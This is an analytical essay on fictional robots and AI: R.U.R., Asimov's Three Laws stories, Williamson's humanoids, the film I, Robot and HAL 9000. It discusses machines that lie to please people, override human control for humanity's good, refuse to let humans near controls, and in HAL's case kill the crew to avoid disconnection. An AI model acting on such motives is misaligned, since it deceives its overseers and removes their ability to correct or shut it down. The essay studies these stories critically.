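Čapek never states that Damon founded the union, but he gives the audience little reason to suspect anyone else. The evidence therefore favours Gall's explanation over Busman's, provided Gall's few hundred robots could command the rest. The main gap in Gall's explanation is the cramp, which ordinary robots had long before he altered any of them. Radius and Damon may therefore have drawn on some resistance that already existed.

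### What the robots learned from history books

By the last act, Alquist is the only human left. On the morning of the attack, Helena had burned the instructions for making robots, because she wanted to close the factory and because women everywhere had stopped having children. Without the instructions, the robots cannot make more of themselves and are dying out. Five of them come to Alquist for the instructions, which he doesn't have. One begs him for pity and says that they are afraid, though earlier in the play the robot Marius had not known what pity was.

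Alquist asks the robots why they destroyed humanity. One answers that they wanted to be like people, and to become people. Another, Damon, adds that being like people means killing and ruling, and he tells Alquist to read "the history books" and "the books written by people."

This is plain imitation, and it fits Domin's first description of the robots. They have perfect memories and no original ideas, so when they need to know how to behave as masters, they can only repeat what they have read. Much of what they do is copied from people, including forming a union, a central committee and a government. When Domin reads out their leaflet, he asks, "Who the hell taught them to use phrases like that?" Radius had free access to the library, and missionaries and anarchists were lecturing the robots before Helena arrived.

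There are good reasons not to trust Damon's explanation completely. He gives it after the killing, to justify it to Alquist, the last surviving human, who replies that nothing is less like mankind than its image. History books also describe doctors, treaties and the abolition of slavery, so a reader who finds only murder in them is reading selectively. And the robots must already have wanted to be like people before they could learn how from books. Gall's alteration is the most likely cause of that wish.

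Another possible explanation, which the characters overlook, is that the robots have kept the values of the factory that made them. In their leaflet, they call humans parasites and insist that work must go on. Radius spares Alquist because he builds houses. After the massacre, the robots lengthen their working hours and fill every warehouse with goods that nobody will use. When Alquist asks who the goods are for, they say the next generation. Young Rossum designed the robots only to work, so once they could despise anything, they might well despise people who had stopped working. On this view, the contempt comes from the robots' design, and Gall only made them able to feel it.

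### Kinyon on the fear of death

*The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon 1999, in *Science Fiction Studies*) lists the cramp, the pain nerves and the irritability among the causes of the rebellion, but Kinyon thinks the robots become human mainly by facing death. Sulla does not know what dying is, but Radius tells Helena to send him to be destroyed because he refuses to serve. Damon offers his body for the good of all robots, and Primus offers his for love.

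Kinyon uses the German philosopher Hegel to explain Radius. In Hegel's account, a mind becomes fully aware of itself by making another mind recognise it, and it proves its independence by risking its life. The one who dares to die becomes the master, and the other becomes the slave. But the master comes to depend on the slave's work, while the slave gains independence by doing it. A master who kills his opponent gets no recognition, because the dead cannot give it. Radius wants to be the master of people, but he has them all killed, so they cannot recognise him.

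Kinyon finds support in the Czech text. Czech verb endings indicate the subject, so a speaker can leave out the word for "I". Radius leaves it out when he says he wants no master and when he says he wants to be the master of others, but he includes it, as *já*, when he says he wants to be the master of people. He also tells Helena that humans "make unnecessary words", a phrase as odd in Czech as in English. Kinyon takes it as the remark of a worker who judges everything, even talk, as a product.

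Damon orders Alquist to experiment on living robots, and Alquist chooses him. Damon asks "Why must it be me?" but goes. He screams at Alquist to keep cutting, then staggers back onstage in a bloody sheet, saying it is better to be alive. Kinyon reads this as a criticism of Kant's ethics, in which people must act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Damon makes a rule for all robots and discovers, when it applies to him, that he is a particular robot who wants to live.

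Kinyon's reading explains very well how the robots change between the first scene and the last. It explains the revolt less well, because Damon learns to value his life only after he has helped to kill everyone else. It also starts from Radius's wish for recognition without explaining how a robot came to have that wish. Kinyon treats Radius as the author of the leaflet, but it arrives by ship from abroad, so Damon is at least as likely to have written it.

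Radius's courage is also hard to judge from his lines alone, because his offer to go on the scrap heap sounds much like Sulla's willingness to let Marius take her away. Čapek's 1923 text has a test that Wyllie's translation lacks. Gall listens to Radius's heart, tells him he is going to the stamping mill and describes how much it will hurt. Radius trembles, and his heart settles when Gall says it was a mistake. Gall concludes that "the rascal" is no longer a robot. This Radius knows what death is and fears it, so his defiance takes more courage than Sulla is capable of.

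### The English version without Damon

The 1923 text is probably still the most used English version, as Cejkova noted in *The upcoming book "R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life"* (2023). It leaves out Damon and gives some of his lines and his place on the dissecting table to Radius, making him the librarian, the rebel leader and the volunteer.

The merger removes the best evidence against Busman's explanation. Gall no longer mentions selling his finest robot to Le Havre, so when a robot organisation appears there, the audience cannot guess who started it. Radius is the only altered leader left. The printed synopsis fills the gap by stating that Gall's few hundred robots were "enough to make ringleaders", a point which Čapek left his characters to dispute.

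The history-books speech survives in a shorter form. Radius says, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." This version omits the robot who says plainly that they wanted to become people, as well as Alquist's reply about mankind and its image. The remaining lines sound more like a sneer than an explanation. But the change helps in one way, because the robot who tells Alquist to read history is now the one Helena put in the library to read everything, and the audience has known him since the second act.

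The 1923 version has a gentler ending. In the fuller text, Alquist cuts into Damon, comes out covered in blood and tries to wash his hands clean. In the 1923 version, he follows Radius into the dissecting room but loses his nerve and comes straight out. In both, Alquist later sends Primus and the robot Helena out as a new Adam and Eve. The 1923 play stops there. In the fuller text, Alquist then reads aloud from Genesis, where God tells the first couple to multiply and to have dominion over every living thing, and he rejoices that life will not perish. Kinyon points out that the Czech Bible's word for this dominion contains *pán*, the word for "master" that Radius used. The new couple may be kinder than Radius, but they start with the same instruction to rule.

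Selver may not be to blame for these cuts. The course blog post *RUR* (2013) quotes the scholar Robert Philmus, who calls the English text "translation by committee" and doubts that any edition represents what Selver originally wrote. Philmus identified two published versions, one American and one British, and Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) identifies a third. Blackbird's introduction to the play (2022) describes the acting edition that also credits Playfair as apparently adapted from the New York production's text.

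Čapek himself doubted the ending. In a letter that Kinyon quotes, he told his wife, Olga, that he had been unwell and had searched almost convulsively for some resolution in agreement and love. The Czech word he used for "convulsively" comes from the same root as the word for the robots' cramp.

### Čapek on men and robots

George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London. Čapek thought the critics were paying too much attention to the robots, and he replied in an article, "The Meaning of R.U.R.", which Reilly (2011) dates to July 1923. He confessed he "was much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Jerz).

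One sentence cannot show which explanation Čapek believed, if any, but it suggests a way to read the argument in Helena's drawing room, where most of the people explain the revolt by their own line of work. Gall, the physiologist, blames the robots' nerves, and Busman, the salesman, blames the orders for robots. Alquist, who would rather lay bricks than draw up grand plans, blames science, technology and everyone present. Hallemeier, whose job was to understand how robots behave, says that they simply changed somehow and nobody is to blame. Busman observes that people usually console themselves after something bad happens by looking for a culprit.

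## Asimov's robots and Williamson's humanoids: motives built in by design

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1939, when he was nineteen and tired of plots like that of *R.U.R.* In *The Rest of the Robots* (Asimov, 1964), he complained that under the influence of Frankenstein and Rossum, writers had only one story to tell: "Robots were created and destroyed their creator." He also disliked what he took to be the moral, that people should leave dangerous knowledge alone. He agreed that knowledge brings dangers but thought people could use knowledge to guard against them.

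Asimov's name for the fear behind this plot, the Frankenstein complex, is a little unfair to Mary Shelley. In his own summary of her novel, the monster has a motive, since he finds no place in society and turns on the scientist "in his misery". Čapek's characters offer six reasons for the robots' revolt. Asimov's complaint probably fits the magazine stories he grew up on better than it fits either of the works he blamed.

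Asimov instead treated the robot as a product, whose maker would lose customers if it harmed people. In "Robbie", the opening story of *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a mother wants to get rid of the robot that looks after her eight-year-old daughter. She worries that "some little jigger will come loose" and make it go berserk. Her husband replies that Robbie was built to be a child's companion and can't help being faithful, loving and kind, which no one can say of a human nursemaid. He adds that a robot would stop working altogether long before a fault could alter its rule against harming people. If he is right, a loose part could not make Robbie violent in the way the stolen brain supposedly made Karloff's creature violent.

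Young Rossum tries to make a cheap worker by leaving out its desires, while Asimov's engineers give their robots desires and try to choose the right ones.

### The Three Laws as competing forces

Those wants are the Three Laws of Robotics. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law. Asimov credited the Laws to John W. Campbell, editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, but Campbell said that Asimov already had them in mind. All three first appeared together in "Runaround" in March 1942. "Robbie" is an earlier story, but Asimov added its mention of the First Law later, for the book.

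As written, the Laws form a strict ranking in which any order outweighs any danger to the robot, but in the stories they work more like forces. Each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, whose strength depends on the robot's design and the situation. A higher Law normally produces a stronger potential, but a strong potential from a lower Law can match a weak one from a higher Law.

That is what goes wrong in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942). Two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to repair the failing photocells that protect their station from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, so Donovan tracks his signal and finds that he is circling the pool. When the men get close enough to call him, he invites them to play games, recites scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan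 and runs off, which makes Donovan think he is drunk.

Powell works out the cause. Speedy cost as much as a battleship, so his makers strengthened his Third Law to keep him out of danger. Donovan had casually told Speedy that they needed some selenium and where to get it, without mentioning that their lives depended on it. Near the selenium pool, carbon monoxide is seeping out of the ground, and it corrodes iron, which is most of what Speedy is made of. The closer he gets, the stronger his urge to retreat, until at a certain distance it exactly balances the order. If he goes nearer, he backs away from the danger, and if he goes further away, he turns back to follow the order, so he circles the pool at that distance. Powell guesses that the balance has also upset half the paths in Speedy's brain, which would explain the singing.

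To use invented numbers, suppose a casual order pulls a robot towards the pool with a strength of 10, and an urgent order with a strength of 20. In an ordinary robot, the danger pushes back with a strength of 8 at the pool and 2 less for every mile away from it. Speedy's makers have doubled this, so the danger pushes him back with a strength of 16 at the pool and 4 less for every mile.

| Robot and order (invented figures) | Pull of the order | Push of the danger at the pool | Result |
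|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot, casual order | 10 | 8 | Reaches the pool |
| Speedy, casual order | 10 | 16 | Stops 1.5 miles away, where 16 − (4 × 1.5) = 10 |
| Speedy, casual order, extra gas | 10 | 20 | Stops 2.5 miles away, where 20 − (4 × 2.5) = 10 |
| Speedy, urgent order | 20 | 16 | Reaches the pool |

The men try adding more gas by having two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy runs away from the pool towards them, but he goes back to his circle as the gas drifts off. Powell realises that strengthening either force only moves the point of balance. An urgent order would have worked at the start, but by now Speedy is too confused to take one in.

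Powell therefore walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for only about twenty minutes, and calls for help. His danger brings in the First Law, which might have a strength of 1,000 in the invented figures. That is enough to override the old balance and pull Speedy towards Powell instead of the pool. Powell isn't certain that the plan will work on a robot in Speedy's state. At first Speedy takes one step, stops and starts reciting again. When Powell shouts that he is dying, Speedy picks him up and runs with him to the shade. The men then send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get selenium at all costs, and he is back in 42 minutes.

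Nothing has corrupted Speedy, the robot in "Runaround", who would have circled the pool even on his first day of work. Neither his makers nor Donovan, who gave him the order, did anything very foolish. In the invented figures, an ordinary robot would have coped with Donovan's casual order, and Speedy would have coped with an urgent one. HAL, in *2001*, also has conflicting orders, with much worse results.

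### Herbie's lies and Cutie's religion

In "Liar!" (1941), the robot Herbie goes wrong because an unexplained slip on the assembly line has made him able to read minds. He tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the younger colleague she secretly loves is in love with her. He tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will replace him. Both statements are false, and Calvin's colleague is about to marry someone else. When Calvin learns this, she realises that Herbie has been telling people what they most wanted to hear because the First Law forbids harm of any kind, and a robot who can detect hurt feelings will count them as harm.

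The assembly fault changes Herbie physically but does not give him a new motive. Like Robbie, he wants to avoid hurting people; he just knows about more ways of hurting them. He lies to spare people the pain of an unwelcome answer, but fails to allow for the worse pain of finding out that he lied.

Calvin takes her revenge by giving Herbie a problem with no solution. Bogert and the director want to know what went wrong on the assembly line, but they would feel humiliated if a machine told them. Calvin repeats that Herbie must tell them, because his silence hurts them, and that he must not, because the answer would hurt them, until he screams and collapses for good. "He deserved it," she says, although Herbie never meant any harm and she intended to hurt him.

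Cutie, the robot in "Reason" (1941), does his job perfectly even though he is wrong about nearly everything. Powell and Donovan assemble him on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth, but he refuses to believe that they made him. He starts from the certainty that he exists because he thinks. He also finds it self-evident that no being can create another superior to itself, and he observes that humans are soft, fall unconscious every day and get their energy from food. He concludes that something greater than humans must have made him. He decides that his maker is the station's energy converter, which he calls the Master, and that Earth is an illusion. When the men build another robot in front of him, he says they have only put together parts that the Master created. He converts the station's other robots and locks the men out of the control room.

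Then a storm of electrons hits the beam. If the beam wavers by a hundredth of a millisecond of arc, it will burn hundreds of square miles of Earth. Cutie holds it to within a ten-thousandth of a millisecond. When the astonished men tell him, he is annoyed and says he merely kept the dials in balance, as the Master wished. Powell decides it makes no difference what Cutie believes.

Powell credits the First Law, arguing that Cutie has to protect people "whether he knows it or not" and, because he runs the station better than the men do, has to keep them away from the controls. This explanation is hard to accept because Cutie thinks the people on Earth are imaginary. The magazine version of "Reason" does not mention the Laws, and this part of Powell's speech reads like a fix Asimov made for the book.

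A simpler explanation is that the designers gave Cutie a strong drive to run the station well, and he built a religion around it. In that case Earth was safe because human engineers had put the right dials in front of him. If one of the dials had been faulty, he would have had no reason to look beyond it.

### Nestor 10's pride

"Little Lost Robot" (March 1947) begins with robots that protect people too much. Physicists at an asteroid base sometimes have to work in weak gamma radiation, which is safe for people for half an hour but can destroy a robot's brain. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to drag them out. When the men explain that they are in no danger, the robots answer that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. Orders to keep away have no effect, because the First Law outranks the Second. The government therefore has the company make a few robots, called Nestors, with a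 shortened First Law that forbids them to harm a human being but doesn't require them to prevent harm.

Calvin, who was not consulted about shortening the Law, describes a loophole. A Nestor could drop a heavy weight above a man's head, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, so letting go would not count as harm. Once the weight was falling, the robot could change its mind, and the shortened Law would allow it to do nothing.

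The crisis starts when an overworked physicist, Gerald Black, swears at Nestor 10 and tells him to go and lose himself. Nestor 10 obeys by hiding among 62 identical robots that have the full First Law, and all 63 deny being the one Calvin wants. In her first test, a weight falls towards a man in a chair. The ordinary robots jump up to save him because the First Law compels them, and Nestor 10 copies them. She repeats the test after telling the robots that electric cables will kill any that try to reach the man. The ordinary robots should still jump up, but none of them moves, because one of the group has persuaded the others that they would die before they could save him.

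Finally Calvin sits in the chair herself. She has told the robots that deadly gamma rays will lie between them and her, but she uses harmless infrared. Only Nestor 10 has learned enough physics at the base to tell the difference. He sees no danger and starts forward, expecting the others to do the same, and this reveals which robot he is.

Most of this follows from how the company made him and what Black told him. Bogert points out that Black had every right to command Nestor 10 and gave the order as forcefully as anyone could, so obedience explains both the hiding and the lying. Calvin thinks obedience is only part of the explanation. She says all normal life resents domination, especially by an inferior, and only the First Law makes a robot put up with it. Without that Law, she says, a robot would kill the first person who gave it an order. She believes Black's insults have made Nestor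 10 desperate to prove his superiority, and that he gets worse each time he outwits her. Bogert tells her she is showing a Frankenstein complex.

The ending supports Calvin. When she identifies Nestor 10, he comes towards her, insisting that he is powerful and intelligent and that a mere master, weak and slow, has found him. He puts an arm on her shoulder and forces her to the ground before Black stops him with gamma rays. She thinks the remains of the First Law were holding him back. The order to stay lost could explain why he attacked the person who found him, but neither that order nor the Laws, full or shortened, would explain his pride or his contempt for her.

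Asimov gives two incompatible accounts of what his robots want. Robbie's owner thinks that a robot wants to be kind, so a robot with a weaker First Law should care less about people without hating them. Calvin thinks that the Law restrains something else that the robot wants. Her version is much closer to the plot that Asimov set out to replace, because it implies that even an obedient robot wants to rebel.

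Design may still explain the pride if the company builds in more than the Laws. In "Escape!", another story in the book, Calvin says that people build robot brains "according to human values", and that the company holds patents on emotional brain paths. Robbie sulks when the little girl accuses him of peeking at hide-and-seek, and he loves the story of Cinderella, though no Law requires either. Cutie considers himself far superior to the men but feels "a sort of affection" for them. Perhaps the company builds in humanlike feelings, and the full First Law normally stops the nastier ones from causing harm.

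Learning also plays a part. Nobody installed swear words in Nestor 10, and Calvin assumes he learned their meaning from people's tone and from hearing them before. He had been at the base for only a month, and the men's main complaint about the Nestors was that they were calm, slow and fond of correcting people. Of the robots in these stories, he comes closest to a fall from impartiality. The shortened Law makes the fall possible, but it also takes his pride and Black's insults.

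### Looking after humanity

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines manage the world economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed some small failures. A steel company is producing too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and output has fallen at a mercury mine in Spain. His experts tell him that the Machines cannot be faulty and that nobody can feed them false data. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the Machines to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the society.

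Calvin thinks the Machines are causing the failures on purpose. They have records of which executives disobey and by how much, so they can adjust their instructions to allow for it. Because they work for everyone, the First Law in their case forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Losing the Machines would harm humanity, so they have to preserve themselves. They do this by easing their opponents out of important jobs, with no more damage than that requires. Self-protection, which comes last in the Three Laws, has become their top priority without anyone rewriting the laws.

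Byerley is horrified that people no longer have any say in their future. Calvin replies that they never did, because they were always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and war.

She admits that her theory is a guess. When Byerley asked a Machine about the failures, it answered that the matter "admits of no explanation", and she takes this to mean that an explanation would make people unhappy. This reasoning is weak because it can treat any error or silence as evidence of wisdom. If the experts were mistaken and a Machine was broken, it might produce the same surplus of steel.

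Asimov named the wider rule in his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The Zeroth Law, which comes before the First, forbids a robot to injure humanity as a whole or to stand by while others injure it. Two robots, Daneel and the mind-reading Giskard, reason their way to the law without any engineer installing it. Giskard then lets a man start a process that will slowly make the Earth's crust radioactive, because he expects this to drive people out to settle the galaxy. The strain of not being sure he is right destroys his brain.

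Design explains less here than in "Runaround", because the makers specified a concern for people and the robots themselves derived from it a rule that allows them to sacrifice people. Even Daneel has doubts about this rule. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), he says that a robot can judge an injury to a person, but that "Humanity is an abstraction." The computer in *Colossus* also acts for humanity's good, but has no such doubts.

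### Williamson's perfect servants

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in *Astounding* in 1947, four months after the magazine published "Little Lost Robot". Underhill, who sells household robots in a small town, finds that a rival has opened a shop for "The Perfect Mechanicals". The sign in its window gives their purpose: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The robots, called humanoids, never depart from that directive.

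The humanoids enforce it "gently, impartially, and implacably", according to a Kirkus Reviews notice of the 1996 edition of Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids*. They forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, and consider even driving and scientific research too risky for humans. They drug people who are unhappy about this and operate on the brains of those who resist. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Asimov and Williamson, notes that the surgery removes even the memory of having rebelled.

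Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. He built them to stop people from destroying one another, after armies had used his discoveries to devastate his home planet. He did not trust people to leave the directive alone, so he protected the system from human tampering, and now he cannot change it either. He and Underhill try to destroy the distant machine that controls every humanoid, but they fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and believes that his great invention was a delusion. Underhill quickly assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy too.

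The humanoids pursue the same purpose from the day Sledge switches them on until the end of the story, without anger or self-interest, and they never turn against anyone. Sledge gave them the wrong purpose and then removed any means of correcting it.

Troynovant points out that Williamson's slogan covers the same basic ground as the Three Laws in fewer words. The slogan doesn't rank obeying people against guarding them, but in practice the humanoids put guarding first, so telling one to go away doesn't work. The Three Laws also put protection above obedience, and Asimov's robots behaved just like humanoids when they dragged physicists out of harmless radiation in case a man forgot the time.

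The physicists' solution was to drop the duty to prevent harm, which made Calvin's falling-weight scenario possible. Together, the two stories of 1947 make the duty look dangerous to keep or remove, because a sufficiently capable robot that has it has a reason to control everything people do, while a robot without it may watch them die. An engineer might try making the duty weaker when the danger is slight, so that a robot would ignore half an hour of mild radiation but stop a murder. The varying potentials in "Runaround" seem well suited to this, yet oddly nobody at the base suggests it.

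William Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, takes Williamson's novelette as an example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's stories. The novelette works well as a reply to Asimov, but Williamson was also thinking, he said, about the war, the atomic bombs, and inventions that people make with the best intentions and later regret.

The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", published three years after "With Folded Hands", are more tactful than the humanoids. They hide their control because knowing about it would hurt people's pride, and they leave people something to do. One official tells Byerley that no Machine can replace the cotton buyers, who judge a tuft by feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues, but cannot explain how. Underhill has no such work left, and he sits with his hands folded. But if Calvin is right,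 the people in Asimov's story can't switch off the machines that look after them any more than Underhill can.

### VIKI in the 2004 film

In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), a computer uses similar reasoning to justify force. VIKI, which runs the robot company's systems under the Three Laws, concludes that people's wars and pollution threaten the species, and that protecting humanity requires taking away some freedoms and sacrificing some lives. It uses the company's new household robots to confine people to their homes, and the robots attack those who resist. VIKI says that its understanding of the Laws has evolved, so by its own account it still has the motive its makers gave it and has changed only its view of what that motive requires.

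According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference guides, the film offended Asimov's fans by breaking the Laws. VIKI's reasoning does have precedent in Asimov, since Calvin attributes much of it to the Machines and approves. The fans have a stronger objection to VIKI's killings. The Machines cause a few people to lose their jobs, and Giskard's brain fails under the strain of risking lives for a theory. VIKI has people killed without any sign of strain, which is hard to explain if the First Law still affects its brain at all.

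The film's remedy is the opposite of Calvin's. One robot, Sonny, has a second system that lets him disobey the Laws, and he rejects VIKI's plan because it seems heartless to him. He helps to save everybody, whereas in "Little Lost Robot" loosening the Laws makes a robot dangerous.

### Safety code or plot machine

The Laws would make a poor safety code. They depend on the word "harm", which for Herbie includes a wounded ego and for the humanoids includes almost anything a person might enjoy. They also require a robot to predict the results of its actions, and Giskard's brain fails because he cannot. The Second Law makes a robot take orders from people who are careless, as Donovan was, or angry, as Black was.

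There is also a moral objection, because the robots in these stories seem to have feelings. Robbie cowers when the girl threatens to spank him, and Herbie begs Calvin to stop. In "Runaround", Powell says that the makers of the first talking robots gave them "good, healthy slave complexes", and he considers this sound engineering. Čapek's Helena, who wants to free the robots, would have objected.

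The usual reply to complaints about gaps in the Laws is that Asimov needed them to generate plots. The scholar James Gunn argued in 1982 that the robot stories are best understood through the ambiguity of the Laws, and that Asimov had written 29 variations on it. Most of the stories work like detective fiction, in which a robot behaves strangely and somebody has to work out how the Laws could have led to it. If the Laws had no gaps, there would be nothing to work out.

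This is a good defence of the stories, but Asimov sometimes claimed more for the Laws. He wrote that they apply to every tool, since a tool should be safe to use, do its job and not break too easily. He also called them the only way rational people could deal with robots. The comparison with tools leaves out the difficulty that his own plots depend on, which is that a robot, unlike a screwdriver, has to decide whether its owner would be better off not using it.

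## HAL 9000: a reliable computer given conflicting orders

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has conflicting orders and kills four of the five astronauts in his care, whereas Asimov's Speedy only ran in circles when an order put him in danger. HAL is probably the best-known example of an artificial mind that loses its impartiality. He speaks gently, plays chess, takes an interest in a crew member's sketches and belongs to a series of computers with a perfect record.

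Kubrick never explains on screen why HAL, a reliable computer, reports a fault that isn't there and then starts killing people. Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with him, gave one cause in his novel, and Kubrick gave a different one in an interview. The sequel, *2010*, returns to Clarke's explanation and adds culprits. Many viewers believe HAL when he says that he is protecting the mission and himself. Any explanation has to cover both the false report and the killings, and most explain one better than the other.

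### What happens aboard Discovery

The spaceship Discovery is on its way to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three in hibernation. HAL tells a BBC interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information. The interviewer asks Bowman whether HAL has emotions. Bowman says that HAL acts as if he does, because his programmers wanted him to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

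Later, HAL asks Bowman whether he is having second thoughts about the mission. HAL mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon, the heavy security, and the odd decision to train three of the crew separately and bring them aboard already asleep. Bowman guesses that HAL is working on a psychological report about the crew. HAL agrees, then says "Just a moment" twice and announces that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

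Bowman goes out to fetch the unit, and the two men find nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail. Mission Control reports that its own 9000 computer, HAL's twin, thinks HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. The men shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for working outside the ship, and make sure HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect him if the unit doesn't fail, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

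When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL attacks him with the pod, and he tumbles into space with his air hose loose. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body. While he is gone, HAL shuts off life support to the three sleepers, and when Bowman returns, HAL refuses to let him in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock without a helmet and pulls out HAL's memory units one by one. HAL pleads with him, says that he is afraid, and finally sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until he stops.

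A recorded message then starts to play, in which Heywood Floyd, a senior official, explains that explorers have found a black monolith on the Moon, which sent a radio signal towards Jupiter. Only HAL, of everyone on board, knew this. This is as close as Kubrick comes to giving a cause for the killings, and nobody in the film connects them with HAL's secret. Centauri Dreams' *The People's Space Odyssey* (2020) lists HAL's motive among the film's mysteries, along with the monoliths.

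Floyd's message changes the meaning of an earlier scene. HAL already knew the secret when he told Bowman that he suspected something odd about the mission. He may have been checking whether Bowman suspected anything, or looking for a way to share what he knew. Seconds later, HAL made his false report about the antenna.

### The explanation that Kubrick left out

*2001* (Kubrick and Clarke, 1965), an earlier draft screenplay, leaves much less to guess. Poole has heard that the sleeping crew members know something about the mission that he and Bowman don't. The two men decide to ask HAL, reasoning that nobody would keep anything from him. HAL dodges the question at first, so Poole reads him a list of statements to confirm or deny. The last is that the mission has no purpose beyond continuing the space programme and learning about the planets, and HAL says this is true.

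After the killings, a Mission Control expert called Simonson plays back a tape of that answer. He says HAL was strongly programmed to tell the truth about everything else but had orders to lie about this. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," Simonson says, and he thinks the conflict gave HAL something like a neurosis. It centred on the radio link with Earth, perhaps because HAL blamed the people there for his orders, and the threat of disconnection was the final trigger.

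Simonson admits that this is very speculative, and an earlier scene in the same draft gives a reason to doubt it. Mission Control tells the crew that other recent 9000s have made obsessional errors of this kind, possibly because of over-programming. Those computers presumably had no monolith to hide, so a 9000 may go wrong in this way even without a guilty secret.

In the finished film, HAL, not the crew, asks the questions, and Simonson is gone. Kubrick told the critic Joseph Gelmis, in an interview printed in *The Film Director as Superstar*, that some ambiguity was valuable because it let viewers fill in the experience themselves. The first viewers couldn't turn to Clarke's novel for an explanation because, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *2001* entry, Kubrick delayed its publication until the film had been showing for three months.

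### The secret in Clarke's novel

Clarke wrote the novel alongside the film, and he recalls in a note to *2010* (Clarke, 1982) that he sometimes revised it after seeing footage based on an older version of the story. The novel and film differ in many details. In the novel, *2001* (Clarke, 1968), the ship is going to Saturn, and the three hibernating crew members know about the monolith. The planners kept it secret from Bowman and Poole because they would be giving television interviews and might reveal something by accident.

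One short chapter describes HAL's mind from the inside. His only purpose is to carry out his program, and deliberate error is unthinkable to him. Even hiding the truth gives him a sense of wrongness that, in a human, would be guilt. He has been brooding over the secret for a hundred million miles, and his colleagues will soon find out that he helped deceive them. He has begun to make mistakes but, "like a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms", he would deny it.

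This explanation is based on HAL's design. His makers built him to report accurately, and the planners gave him an order he could not obey without a kind of inaccuracy. Clarke describes the result in human terms, as guilt and neurosis, but the guilt comes from what HAL's makers built him to do. That makes it easier to believe than feelings that appear simply because a machine is intelligent.

Clarke also offers some evidence for the official theory. One of the two 9000s at Mission Control has gone mad in the same way and is having therapy, and Bowman takes this as a sign that the theory is right. The evidence would be stronger if Clarke said what orders that computer had and how the other one was doing. In the film, HAL's twin stays sane and correctly reports his error. Kubrick and Clarke also considered putting two HALs aboard Discovery. The Register's *2001* (2018) describes an early script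 with a benevolent second HAL, and in a draft scene quoted in Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, the second HAL tells Bowman to go ahead and disconnect the first because he has become "dangerously unreliable". If both had been keeping the same secret, a fault in one machine would have been a more natural explanation than their orders.

### From a secret to four deaths

People often summarise Clarke's explanation as a chain of reasoning:

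1. HAL has to report accurately.
2. He has to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and Poole.
3. They ask him about it, so he can't do both.
4. Contact with Earth threatens to expose him, so he tries to cut it off.
5. If the crew are dead, he has nobody left to deceive.

The third step comes from the 1965 draft. In the novel, nobody asks HAL such a direct question, so he could obey both orders by keeping quiet. Clarke therefore needs a stricter rule, under which hiding a fact is already a kind of error. Clarke writes that HAL feels this way, which is plausible enough for a computer built to keep a crew informed.

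The fourth step is harder to follow because the people on Earth gave HAL the secret, so he can't be hiding it from them. They could expose his mistakes, and Mission Control has noticed some small irregularities, but reporting an imaginary fault is bound to draw attention to his mistakes. Clarke explains that HAL isn't reasoning. The link with Earth has become "the voice of a conscience he could no longer fully obey", and he would never admit, even to himself, that he is trying to break it.

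The fifth step has two serious gaps as a motive for murder. Mission Control planned to tell Bowman and Poole everything as they approached Saturn, so HAL could have ended the conflict by waiting. The sleepers already knew the secret, so killing them did not reduce the number of people he had to deceive.

Clarke fills these gaps with HAL's fear of disconnection. He writes that HAL might have coped with the conflict, as most people cope with their neuroses, if nobody had threatened to switch him off. HAL has never slept, so he doesn't know that one can wake up again, and he takes disconnection for death. This fear explains the novel's timing very well. The antenna swings away from Earth just as Mission Control is telling the crew how to disconnect HAL. He kills the hibernating crew members after Bowman threatens to disconnect him and starts to wake them.

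The explanation also depends on two less obvious premises. HAL has orders to continue the mission alone in an emergency, so he can kill the crew without abandoning his purpose. He also seems to have nothing like Asimov's First Law. Lying to Bowman makes HAL ill, but he is prepared to suffocate Bowman "without rancor" and without pity.

Once the explanation includes HAL's fear of disconnection, the secret is only an indirect cause of the deaths. It leads HAL to make mistakes, the mistakes lead people to talk of disconnecting him, and that talk leads him to kill. A computer that made the same mistakes because of a loose wire would have faced the same threat and might have reacted the same way. If someone had tried to disconnect HAL on his first day, he would presumably have resisted too. HAL may therefore change less than he seems to, because he was always capable of killing but previously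 had no reason to.

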